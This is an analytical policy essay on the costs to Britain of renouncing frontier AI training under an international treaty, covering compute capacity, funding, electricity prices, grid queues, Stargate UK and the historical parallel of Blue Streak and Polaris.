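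Under this reading Britain would lose no jobs or tax today, but Ineffable and any later British company like it could not train at the frontier under British ownership. American companies in London could still employ Londoners to do so. A founder with a promising model would therefore have a strong reason to sell to an American company or to set up in California from the start. Ministers could block the sale under the 2021 Act, but the company would still be unable to build the model.

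A broad promise would cover anyone in Britain who contributed to frontier AI, whoever owned the model and wherever it was trained. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly promise not to assist anyone in a prohibited activity, and must apply the ban to everyone on their territory. Under a broad promise, DeepMind's Gemini researchers in London would have to change their work or leave the country.

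The Treasury would then lose much of the tax they pay. If what is probably Britain's largest AI employer closed its whole office, the loss would be roughly £400 million a year, using the same guess about income tax. Employees who couldn't move would lose their jobs and perhaps some of their share awards. Alphabet would have to pay for relocation and might ask the government for compensation. The countries still building frontier AI would not have to compensate Britain for these losses unless the treaty required it.

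The office could stay partly open, because a treaty could allow DeepMind's scientific research, such as predicting the structure of proteins, to continue. But that research would be hard to separate from frontier AI work. An engineer in London might write software that speeds up both a biology model and the next Gemini, and a safety researcher who makes Gemini less dangerous also helps Google to release it. Inspectors could enforce a ban on named teams or whole employers more easily than they could judge each task, but a ban on whole employers would also stop the biology.

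Fewer of Gemini's leaders now work in London because of Google's shift to California, so Britain would probably give up less by making a broad promise than it would have a year ago. It also has less to offer in return for a deal. If the shift continues, Britain could lose most of what it would have given up under a broad promise without getting anything in return.

Whether the promise would make anyone safer depends on what other countries agree to. Under a universal cap, DeepMind's staff in Mountain View would have to stop as well, so Alphabet could not avoid the ban by moving its London team. If the United States kept building while Britain stopped, many of the London researchers would do the same work in California. Britain would lose the office, while Google would keep most of the same staff and China would face much the same competitor.

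British negotiators could therefore ask for an exemption that let people in Britain work for any developer the treaty allowed to build frontier AI. The United States would have little reason to object, since it would keep the researchers' work either way. China might object that London had become an extension of the American labs, but it would have to explain why having the researchers in California would be better.

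## Could Britain train a frontier model of its own?

Letting London researchers work for American developers would keep jobs in Britain but would not give it a model of its own. Someone in the country would have to train one, and Britain's largest public computer would need more than a decade to repeat the training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. How close Britain could get to the frontier matters to the bargain because it determines *p*, the chance that Britain would lose anything by promising not to build.

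### The public machines

The state's AI computers belong to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on them. The main one is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips (UK government, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*) and cost £225 million (The Next Web, 2025). In November 2025 it ranked eleventh in the TOP500, an international ranking of supercomputers (University of Bristol, *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*). AI companies don't enter many of their biggest machines, so Isambard-AI would rank lower in a complete list.

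Cambridge has two smaller machines, Dawn and Zenith. Dawn has 1,024 Intel chips. Zenith cost £36 million, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). The government had promised it by spring 2026, and it opened to its first users in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The core count in its TOP500 entry implies about 576 AMD chips. Each is roughly two and a half times as fast as one of Isambard's chips, so Zenith as a whole is about a quarter as fast as Isambard.

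The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to spend more than £1 billion expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", according to its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations a second. Some of the new capacity will be rented from cloud companies.

The biggest addition will be a £750 million AI supercomputer. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to universities and others that might host it, says the first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in the financial year 2029–30. In July, DSIT was still looking for a site. It has set aside £400 million of the budget for specialised chips, largely for running finished models, which leaves £350 million for general-purpose AI chips and the data centre. The machine would draw 20 to 30 megawatts. At about 2 kilowatts a chip, the rate used in the earlier estimate for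 Astra, that is enough for 10,000 to 15,000 chips, whereas Astra used more than 100,000.

Another planned supercomputer, at the University of Edinburgh, also has a budget of up to £750 million. It will mostly run scientific simulations, such as climate models. DSIT planned to open it in 2027, but in June 2026 the government was still preparing to invite bids, according to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Such plans do not always go ahead. The government shelved £500 million once earmarked for Isambard-AI and Dawn, according to TechRepublic's *UK's Most Powerful Supercomputer Goes Live*.

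### How long would a frontier run take?

The computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed they achieve, times the length of the run in seconds. An Isambard chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in large runs spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and 35% of peak speed is a typical assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the whole machine could do:

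5,448 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Isambard's official speed of 21 exaFLOPS would give a result four times as large, but it is the wrong figure for this calculation because it counts 8-bit arithmetic, as slides in *Isambard-AI* from the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), a public research body, show. Developers have mostly trained models in 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower and more precise. Nvidia's 8-bit figure also assumes that the chip can skip many calculations because they involve zeros. Some developers now train partly in 8-bit, which might at best double Isambard's useful speed.

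Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that Elon Musk's xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. OpenAI has not published a total for Astra. The same formula gives 7 to 9 × 10²⁶ if its 100,000 GPUs were Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run took the 90 to 120 days that Infobae reported.

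| Training run | Operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 2 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 years |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 7–9 × 10²⁶ | 11–15 years |

The last two rows are rough estimates, but even if the Astra figure were three times too high, Isambard-AI would still need about four years, and OpenAI would have released several newer models by then.

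No single project will get the whole machine, either. A 90-day run on all of it would take nearly 12 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The *AI open access call* from UKRI, the main public research funder, offers up to 8 million GPU-hours across all its projects and no more than 1.4 million to any one of them. The government's Sovereign AI programme gives a start-up up to 1 million, according to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. At 35% of peak speed, a million GPU-hours comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is four times the compute used to train GPT-3 and a sixteenth of that used to train GPT-4.

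Demand already far exceeds supply. Start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in the programme's first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), while all of Isambard-AI provides about 48 million a year. Ministers could reserve the machine for one national project, but that would take time from medical researchers and from AISI, which DSIT has promised guaranteed access.

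The 2030 expansion would help a good deal, but the enlarged AIRR will not work as a single machine, because its chills will sit at several sites and in rented clouds, and many of them will suit inference better than training. If it did, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months and Astra's in seven to nine, though Astra would be four years old by then.

### What would it cost?

The British government could afford one frontier training run. Infobae's estimate for Astra is $500 million to $1 billion, or about £370 million to £750 million, which is at most the price of the new supercomputer. The government could rent the chips, probably abroad, since a British site would also need a supply of electricity.

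But a frontier developer needs more than one training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than the final runs of the models it released. Suppose a British laboratory spent £560 million on a run, the middle of Infobae's range, and twice that on experiments. If it also hired 200 researchers at £2.3 million each, the average cost of OpenAI's British staff, it would need about £2.1 billion a year, and more for each new generation of models.

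That is roughly what Britain has promised for all public research computing between 2025 and 2030. It is also less than 3% of planned defence spending, which the Cabinet Office gives as £298 billion over four years. The government could find the money if it thought a British frontier model was essential to national security, but current spending doesn't suggest that ministers think so.

The £500 million Sovereign AI programme also invests in start-ups. In the October Budget the Chancellor added £60 million to its fund, for AI in industry and robotics, and £80 million to its procurement scheme. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), AISI got £120 million in the same Budget, and AI security as a whole got more than £415 million, about three times the £140 million added for Sovereign AI. techUK calls the Sovereign AI money modest by global standards. The first two procurement contracts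 were worth £3.1 million and £2 million.

The largest headline figure is £1.1 billion, reported in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. Its figures match those in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (June 2026), which counts both public and private investment. The £750 million supercomputer accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The government's press release called that money new, but DSIT's notice to potential hosts describes the machine as a continuation of the AIRR expansion, for which the department had already promised more than £1 billion. If the supercomputer is funded from that promise, the new public money comes to only about £180 million, made up of £120 million for developing chips, £45 million for training engineers and £18 million for hardware security. The state-owned British Business Bank may also invest up to £150 million in a private fund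 for hardware companies, from which it would expect a return.

The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* points out that the only near-term spending in the plan was £150 million on inference chips, of which DSIT had already announced £100 million. Hardly any of the £1.1 billion would fund model training.

Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) puts the British plan at $1.47 billion, which those companies would spend in about 18 hours. This comparison overstates the gap a little, because their spending includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve customers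 worldwide. A British developer would need to match only what one company spends on training its models, which is still billions of dollars a year.

Britain's best hope of raising that kind of money is private investment. Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank have both invested in Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Its investors had already put in $1.1 billion, more than one and a half times the Sovereign AI programme's original budget for all the companies it supports.

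### Is Lumen Sovereign a frontier model?

Cosine intends to build Lumen Sovereign from scratch on its own datasets rather than adapt an open-weight model, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026). Customers will run the model on their own computers, without sending data outside. Cosine expects them to use it to investigate money-laundering alerts, review legal documents, test computer defences and coordinate clinical trials.

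Lloyds, NatWest, the London Stock Exchange Group, Thales UK and Babcock are also partners, and Vodafone Business joined in July. They have signed memoranda of understanding to help Cosine decide what the model should do and how secure it must be. Such memoranda do not usually oblige anyone to buy the product.

Cosine aimed to have Lumen ready to deploy by the end of 2026. In October techUK still described it as under development, and no test results had appeared by early December. The deadline may slip, which would not be unusual for a company founded in 2023 that is training a large model for this many partners.

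It isn't fair to call Lumen a frontier model. Cosine's computing allocation doesn't appear to be public, but it can't exceed the capacity of Isambard-AI, where Cosine will do all the training. If Cosine used every chip from the announcement on 8 June until the end of December, it would do about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a twentieth of the lower estimate for Astra. With the programme's usual maximum of a million GPU-hours, it would do about a five-hundredth of that estimate. A run of that size would only just exceed MIRI's treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations.

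"Sovereign" describes Lumen better, although it will run on chips designed by an American company. A bank or ministry that held the weights on its own premises could keep using the model whatever the US government did. Lumen doesn't need to match Astra to be useful in this way, since a smaller model with good specialist data may be adequate for sorting money-laundering alerts.

### Is catching up cheap?

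An optimist could object that Britain doesn't need Astra's computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. There is good evidence of these gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

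In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, on Nvidia chips much like Isambard-AI's. V3 competed with the best American chatbots of the day on many tests. Isambard-AI could complete a run of that size in three weeks using all its chips.

If the compute requirement keeps halving every eight months, in three years a model as good as Astra will need about 1/22 as much compute. Isambard-AI could then train one in six to eight months, and an AIRR twenty times as large could do it in under two weeks.

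But the leading labs benefit from the same efficiency gains and use them to build better models. If frontier computing grows fourfold a year, as Clifford assumed, and efficiency nearly triples, the effective size of a frontier run grows about elevenfold a year. On the assumptions above, Astra's cluster was about 46 times as fast as Isambard-AI, and at that rate the frontier advances that far in about 19 months. So a British team with all of Isambard-AI for 90 days, and methods as good as OpenAI's, might produce a model roughly at the frontier of early 2025.

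By 2030 the gap would be wider. Frontier computing would have grown 256-fold in four years and the AIRR about twentyfold, so the difference in speed would be nearly 600-fold and the delay a little over two and a half years. Both figures are probably optimistic. A British team would know only the methods other developers had published, and Ho's estimates predate the recent reliance on reinforcement learning, which may not become more efficient at the same rate. DeepSeek's figure also left out its earlier research and failed experiments, which a newcomer would have to pay for.

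Open-weight models follow the leaders much more closely. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months on average. But the developers keeping that pace are companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have large teams and their own computers, so their success is weak evidence that Britain could do the same.

Britain can get a fairly recent model for almost nothing by downloading one. Doubleword's £2 million contract will give the government leading open-weight models on British infrastructure for 18 months. A British frontier laboratory would cost about a thousand times that amount each year. Most of what ministries and hospitals want from AI does not require the newest model, so they would probably gain little from the extra spending. Cyber defence is an exception, because an attacker with this year's model could find weaknesses that a defender using last year's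 would miss.

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that this kind of independence amounts to "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty", since foreign companies still control the most capable models. Those companies also decide whether to publish their next models. As long as they keep publishing them, Britain would lose less by renouncing frontier training than its ministers might fear. But an agreement meant to limit the spread of powerful AI might well forbid developers to publish their weights, and Britain would then lose its cheap substitute just as it gave up the right to train a frontier model of its own.

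## Do electricity prices and the grid rule out frontier AI in Britain?

High electricity prices and long waits for grid connections together make it unlikely that anyone will train a frontier model in Britain this decade. They don't rule out a British-owned frontier model, since its developer could train it abroad. By official averages, industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The bigger obstacle is the wait for a grid connection, which may last until the 2030s for a large new site.

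### What Britain pays for power

The government compares industrial electricity prices using data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly rich countries. In 2023 British industry paid 25.85 pence per kilowatt-hour, against 17.84 in France and 6.48 in the United States, according to AOL's *Britain paying highest electricity prices*. *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest*, by the energy blogger David Turver, gives the British price for 2024 as 26.63 pence, the highest of the 25 countries that reported one, though the table had no American figure that year. Norway makes nearly all its electricity from hydropower and wind, and wholesale power in its north has cost well under half the British price in recent years.

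These averages include many small firms, and big users negotiate better deals. The energy department's *Quarterly Energy Prices* (2026) puts the average for British manufacturers at 17.47 pence in the first quarter of 2026. The research foundation Nesta reports that the very largest manufacturers paid about 12 pence in 2025, while small ones paid over 25.

A new data centre might not get the 12-pence price, because part of the discount comes from subsidies for energy-intensive manufacturing. Official figures also differ on what large users pay. Turver, in *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025*, cites a European comparison in which large industrial users in Britain paid 25.33 pence in the first half of 2025, more than twice the median of 14 EU countries.

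Electricity is also expensive elsewhere in Europe. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* estimates that energy-intensive industry in the European Union paid roughly double the American price in 2025.

### Why it costs so much

In each half-hour, the wholesale market takes the cheapest offers of electricity first until it has enough to meet demand. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for everyone, and in Britain that plant usually burns gas. Researchers at the UK Energy Research Centre estimate that gas generates only a third of the country's electricity but drives the price of up to 90% of it, according to Newswav's *Wholesale gas costs blamed for rises in household energy bills*. France gets most of its power from nuclear stations, so gas affects its prices less.

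Suppliers then add the cost of building and balancing the grid, and levies that pay for older renewable energy projects. Turver blames these charges for Britain's high prices. He points out that British industry pays slightly less for gas than the IEA median, and concludes that gas can't be the cause. That doesn't follow, because a country can pay an ordinary price for gas and still have expensive electricity if gas sets its price more often than elsewhere.

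The steel industry is a useful test of how much the levies matter, because the government already exempts it from many of the added charges. British steelmakers still expect to pay £90.55 per megawatt-hour (about 9.1p per kilowatt-hour) in 2026–27, against £60.64 (6.1p) in France, according to SteelOrbis' *UK steelmakers face 49% higher electricity prices than French competitors in 2026-27* (2026). The trade association UK Steel, which produced the estimates and is campaigning for cheaper power, says that wholesale prices now account for most of the remaining difference. Removing the levies would therefore lower British prices, but not to French levels, let alone American ones.

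Building more wind farms would reduce Britain's exposure to gas prices but would not make its electricity cheap. Nesta puts the guaranteed price in the latest offshore wind auction at around £91 per megawatt-hour before network charges, while American industry paid about £65 in 2023 with all charges included.

### What the price gap costs a large site

A 1-gigawatt data centre in Britain would be somewhat larger than Epoch AI's estimate for the computing hardware at Abilene. Running at full power all year, it would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (8.76 million megawatt-hours), roughly 3% of the country's electricity consumption. Every extra £10 per megawatt-hour would add £87.6 million to its yearly electricity bill.

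The chips and buildings would cost far more than the power. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At the lower figure, the site would cost about £37 billion, of which £26 billion is Nvidia equipment. If that equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts fifteen, the site costs about £5.9 billion a year before interest. This is probably low. Renting half a million chips at Infobae's middle price of $3 an hour would cost about £9.7 billion a year, although that includes the owner's electricity, staff and profit.

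Electricity for the same site would cost about £570 million a year at the American price of 6.48 pence. The table shows how much more it would cost in Britain.

| British price per kWh | Yearly electricity bill | Extra cost over the US | Extra cost as a share of chips and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.85p (average industrial user, 2023) | £2.26 billion | £1.70 billion | 29% |
| 17.47p (average manufacturer, early 2026) | £1.53 billion | £0.96 billion | 16% |
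| 12p (largest manufacturers, 2025) | £1.05 billion | £0.48 billion | 8% |

A site this big would have a lot of bargaining power, so its price would probably fall between the lower two rows. Its total costs would then be 7% to 15% higher than in the United States. That difference would matter to a company choosing between Texas and Teesside, but a government that badly wanted the site at home could cover it for £500 million to £1 billion a year.

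Delay costs more than the gap in electricity prices. If the developer bought the chips and the grid connection came a year late, the idle equipment would lose about £5.2 billion of its value, as much as the price gap in the bottom row would cost over almost eleven years. A sensible developer would not buy chips before it was sure of the power, but waiting would leave it further behind the leaders. If frontier computing grows fourfold a year, then by the time a site opens three years late, the leaders will be using 64 times as much computing as when it was due to open. Newer chips would do more with the same gigawatt, but nowhere near 64 times more.

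### Waiting for the grid

A developer that wants power for a large site applies to the local network company or, for the biggest loads, to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that plans and balances the grid in Great Britain. Engineers work out which substations and lines need strengthening, and the developer gets an offer with a date and a price. If it accepts, it puts up money as security and waits for the network company to do the work, which may also need planning permission.

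In July 2025 the queue for grid connections stood at 771 gigawatts and some connections took a decade, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025). The institute is a think tank that has received large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle. Britain's peak demand is under 50 gigawatts. Most of the queue was proposed power stations and batteries, many of them speculative. They held their places because the National Energy System Operator (NESO) dealt with applications in the order they arrived.

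Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved a new system for grid connections in April 2025. NESO now favours projects that can show they are ready to build, for example by holding rights to the land. Power stations and batteries must also fit the government's energy plans, but data centres only have to be ready.

The reform let NESO clear out many stalled energy projects, which should free some capacity, but it did much less for data centres. The queue of sites that want to consume power grew from about 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to about 125 by June 2025. Owning land is an easy test to pass, so a serious AI developer can still be stuck behind dozens of others that have passed it. Ministers could move the most important projects up the queue, but they would have to choose which ones, and the developers they moved back would object.

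Nscale, the London data-centre company, has run into this problem at Loughton in Essex. It planned a £2 billion site there with Microsoft as its main customer, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). The press called the site Britain's largest AI supercomputer, and its first phase was to draw about 50 megawatts, a twentieth of the site in the example. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly pulled out after learning that Loughton might not get enough power until the early to mid-2030s (Slashdot, *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up*, 2026).

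Developers could avoid the queue by generating their own power, as some American data centres do with gas turbines. But British manufacturers paid 3.73 pence per kilowatt-hour for gas in early 2026, according to DESNZ, and even an efficient power station turns only a little over half of the gas's energy into electricity. The fuel alone would therefore cost about 7 pence per kilowatt-hour of electricity, more than the entire American price, before the cost of carbon permits and turbines.

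### AI Growth Zones

The government's main answer is the AI Growth Zone, an area where data centres get help securing planning permission, power and customers. The government has named five: Culham in Oxfordshire, North East England, north Wales, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in January 2026 that they had generated £28.2 billion of investment and would create more than 15,000 jobs.

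Data centres in the zones get priority for grid connections and in return help the local grid manage demand, according to Nesta. Zones in Scotland and North East England also get cheaper electricity, because those areas often have more wind power than the grid can carry south. Under plans that ministers published in November 2025, the discount would be up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. The full discount would save the 1-gigawatt site about £210 million a year, or more than two-fifths of the smallest price gap in the table.

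The government asked applicants for sites that could reach 500 megawatts by 2030. Five zones of that size would provide 2.5 gigawatts. The government estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts for AI by 2030, and the Tony Blair Institute puts the country's data-centre capacity at about 1.8 gigawatts, much of it unsuited to AI. The zones would supply well under two-thirds of the missing capacity unless some grew far beyond the minimum.

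There is not much in the zones yet. The department's January update listed taking them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported that Cobalt Park, in the North East zone, had about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity in April 2026, but that nobody had applied for planning permission to expand it. The north Wales zone is near the site of planned small nuclear reactors, which are unlikely to produce power before the mid-2030s. The £28.2 billion is mostly money that companies have said they will spend, and the best-known of those projects has stalled.

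### What happened to Stargate UK?

OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced Stargate UK in September 2025, the same week the American and British governments signed a technology agreement. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and that this could grow to 31,000 over time. Nscale named only one site, Cobalt Park.

Stargate UK made little progress in the first quarter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, and OpenAI paused it in April 2026. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reported that OpenAI said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. By "regulation" it largely meant copyright. Ministers had planned to let developers train on copyrighted works without permission,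 but they dropped the idea for the time being after musicians and other artists objected. Nothing published by early December shows that OpenAI has restarted the project.

The energy explanation is only partly convincing. At 2 kilowatts each, 8,000 chips would draw 16 megawatts. Powering them in Britain would cost about £8 million a year more than in the United States if British electricity cost 12 pence per kilowatt-hour, or £27 million more at the 2023 average British price. OpenAI spent nearly ten times the higher figure on its British staff in 2025. High prices would have mattered more if the project had grown to 31,000 chips, but even then the extra cost would have been £30 million to £105 million a year.

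Copyright law is also an odd reason for the pause. It mainly affects training, and the partners had promoted Stargate UK as local computing for public services and national security, which mostly means running finished models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that citing regulation was "laughable", given the rules elsewhere in Europe. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, thought OpenAI was also limiting its risks before selling shares to the public, and perhaps pressing ministers for more support. OpenAI had also decided not to expand its main Stargate site in Texas, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*, even though Texas has cheap power.

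The project may never have been very firm. Дорошенко's *OpenAI та Nvidia відмовляються від Stargate UK*, an article on a Ukrainian gadget site, claims that OpenAI never visited the location and that nobody had confirmed funding or a grid connection. This is a weak source for a serious charge, but the claim is consistent with the absence of a planning application.

Even at full size, Stargate UK would have had less than a third of the chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. When Britain lost the project, it lost domestic computers for running OpenAI's models, not a frontier training site.

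### What has to be in Britain?

A company can train a model far from its offices and customers by sending its data to a cluster in Norway or Texas and bringing back the weights. If Ineffable Intelligence wanted to train a model on Astra's scale, it could rent the chips wherever power was available.

The company would go abroad because no site in Britain could supply 200 megawatts this year, not because of the price of British electricity. Astra's chips would draw a little under 200 megawatts, so a 90-day run would use about 430,000 megawatt-hours. At 12 pence per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about £24 million more in Britain than in the United States, or 3% to 6% of Infobae's estimate for the whole run.

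Training abroad is risky because the host government could stop the run or block the export of the weights. Ministers might accept that risk for a commercial chatbot but not for a model meant for the intelligence agencies.

Models serving ordinary customers can also run abroad. An answer from Virginia reaches London in under a tenth of a second, and British companies use American data centres every day. The case for keeping some of this work in Britain is about who else can see the data or turn off the computers. The Tony Blair Institute lists national security, health, finance and nuclear power as areas where data may be too sensitive to send overseas. It also argues that if public services come to depend on AI, the government needs to be able to keep them running.

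Sensitive government work does not need a gigawatt of power. A 35-megawatt site, the size of the existing one at Cobalt Park, could power about 17,500 modern chips, more than three times the number in Isambard-AI. With electricity at 12 pence per kilowatt-hour, running it in Britain would cost about £17 million a year more than in the United States, a small premium for the security. Britain could reserve space for this in its existing data centres while it waited for more grid capacity.

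Running the whole economy's AI in Britain would take the government's figure of 6 gigawatts, and the grid does limit that. The Tony Blair Institute concludes that Britain "cannot and should not" race to train frontier models, and should use its scarce power to run them. DSIT wants the growth zones to support both training and use. The institute has the better argument while grid connections are this scarce, because power used for training isn't available to hospitals and banks.

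Britain would give up little before the 2030s by promising not to train frontier models on its own soil, since hardly anyone could do it there anyway. Extending the promise to British companies training abroad would be a larger concession, because it would also rule out sites in Norway and Texas.

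## What happened when Britain gave up its own rockets?

Britain stopped building its own rockets twice, and each time it turned to American ones. In 1960 ministers cancelled Blue Streak, a nuclear missile, and in 1971 they cancelled Black Arrow, a satellite launcher. Both decisions left Britain free to start again, but it never did. Giving up Blue Streak turned out well, but only after the American missile meant to replace it was cancelled. Giving up Black Arrow saved a little money, and British satellites have depended on foreign launchers ever since.

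### Why Britain wanted Blue Streak, and why it stopped

In the 1950s Britain relied on jet aircraft called V-bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and each year Soviet air defences would be better able to shoot them down. According to Hill's history of British rocketry, *A Vertical Empire* (2012), work on a missile that could reach Moscow began in 1955. Hill describes an unspoken fear that the United States would not risk its own destruction to save London. He also thinks Britain wanted the bomb to keep its place among the leading powers.

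The Blue Streak missile burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which its crew would have had to load shortly before firing. A Soviet attack could have destroyed it on the ground, so engineers planned to put it in underground launchers. The Space Review estimates that each launcher would have needed as much concrete as 10 to 20 miles of motorway. In 1960 the Chiefs of Staff advised that the missile had no military value, according to a briefing for the prime minister in The National Archives' *British defence policy 1960* (1960).

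Harold Watkinson, the defence minister, announced the cancellation of the Blue Streak missile on 13 April 1960. According to Hansard (1960), the official record of Parliament, he told MPs that Britain had spent about £65 million and would have needed £500 million to £600 million to finish. He said he had acted on military advice, not to save money. The Space Review attributes the cancellation to rising costs. The two explanations overlap, because much of the extra cost came from trying to protect the missile.

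The government meant to keep its nuclear weapons. The briefing recommended keeping a force under Britain's "ultimate control", and at the very least the ability to make its own warheads for whatever missile carried them. Ministers hoped to buy Skybolt, an American missile that Britain's V-bombers could launch in flight. They wanted it "without strings" from about 1965.

Britain had no firm contract to buy Skybolt. Watkinson told MPs only that he understood the Americans would be "favourably disposed" to selling it. George Brown, speaking for the Labour opposition, welcomed the end of Blue Streak but pointed out that Skybolt did not exist yet and that nobody could know whether it ever would.

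### Skybolt fails and Britain gets Polaris

Brown was right to worry. The University of East Anglia's *CSA. Skybolt*, a catalogue entry for the papers of the government scientist Solly Zuckerman, describes American concern about the missile's cost and recurring technical faults. British officials feared embarrassment if the Americans cancelled it.

In December 1962, at Nassau in the Bahamas, President Kennedy told Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, that the United States would not produce the Skybolt missile for its own forces. Skybolt was late and over budget, and the Americans had other weapons. Britain had no other replacement for Blue Streak on the way.

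Kennedy offered to split the remaining development costs equally, after which Britain could order as many Skybolts as it needed. He also suggested Hound Dog, another American air-launched missile. Macmillan refused both and asked for Polaris, which submarines fire from under water. Under the resulting *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (American Presidency Project), the United States would supply Polaris missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would assign the submarines to NATO and aim their missiles according to NATO plans, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

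The Spectator (1962) complained that this exception made no sense. If Washington judged what counted as a supreme national interest, Britain had given up its independent deterrent. If London did, assigning the submarines to NATO did little to reduce the number of national nuclear forces. The wording suggests that London would decide, and the government repeated it to Parliament in April 1963 (Hansard, 1963). The Nassau agreement also committed both countries to work towards a jointly run NATO nuclear force, which NATO never created.

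Macmillan probably could not have threatened to revive Blue Streak, since his own military advisers had written it off. But he had bargaining strength because Britain could make its own warheads and had let American Polaris submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland, and because Kennedy had reason not to humiliate a close ally.

### The terms of the Polaris sale

The two governments turned the Nassau terms into a treaty in April 1963. Under the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), the United States had to provide missiles, launching equipment, navigation systems, training and spare parts in the quantities Britain required. It also had to provide the technical documents Britain needed to operate the equipment and, where necessary, make parts for repairs and modifications. Each country would share its later improvements to the system with the other.

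Britain paid the normal American production cost plus 5% towards research and development done after 1 January 1963, so it paid nothing for the earlier work that had produced the missile. It had to pay in dollars, mostly three months in advance, and could not pass the missiles or information about them to anyone else without American consent. The treaty gave Washington no veto over firing the missiles and had no clause on how either side could end the agreement.

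In 1960 Britain expected to get an air-launched missile by about 1965, with no conditions. It instead got Polaris, a better weapon, but later and with a commitment to NATO. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, two years ahead of the earliest date in the 1960 briefing. Britain later bought Polaris's successor, Trident, under the same Polaris Sales Agreement. The Dreadnought Alliance's *60th Anniversary of the Polaris Sales Agreement* (2023) describes the agreement as a pillar of the nuclear relationship.

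For about a decade after cancelling Blue Streak as a missile, Britain could have resumed building it, because the rocket became the first stage of Europa, a satellite launcher that several European countries were developing together. In July 1970 a minister confirmed that the production facilities still existed, though nobody had ordered a new Blue Streak that year (Hansard, 1970). But new Blue Streaks would have been as vulnerable as the old ones. A British alternative to Polaris would have needed a new missile small enough for a submarine, and no government had much reason to pay for one while Polaris was available.

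### France says no

Kennedy offered Polaris to France on similar terms, according to The Spectator. President Charles de Gaulle turned it down at a press conference in January 1963, where he also rejected Britain's application to join the European Economic Community, partly because he thought Britain was too close to the United States. The British purchase clashed with France's wish for an independent European deterrent, as CVCE's *Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962) explains, so buying Polaris also harmed Britain diplomatically.

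The offer was also worth less to France. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957 and, under a 1958 agreement, received American help with warhead design. France had no such help, no warhead that would fit Polaris and no submarine to carry the missile, and it did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968.

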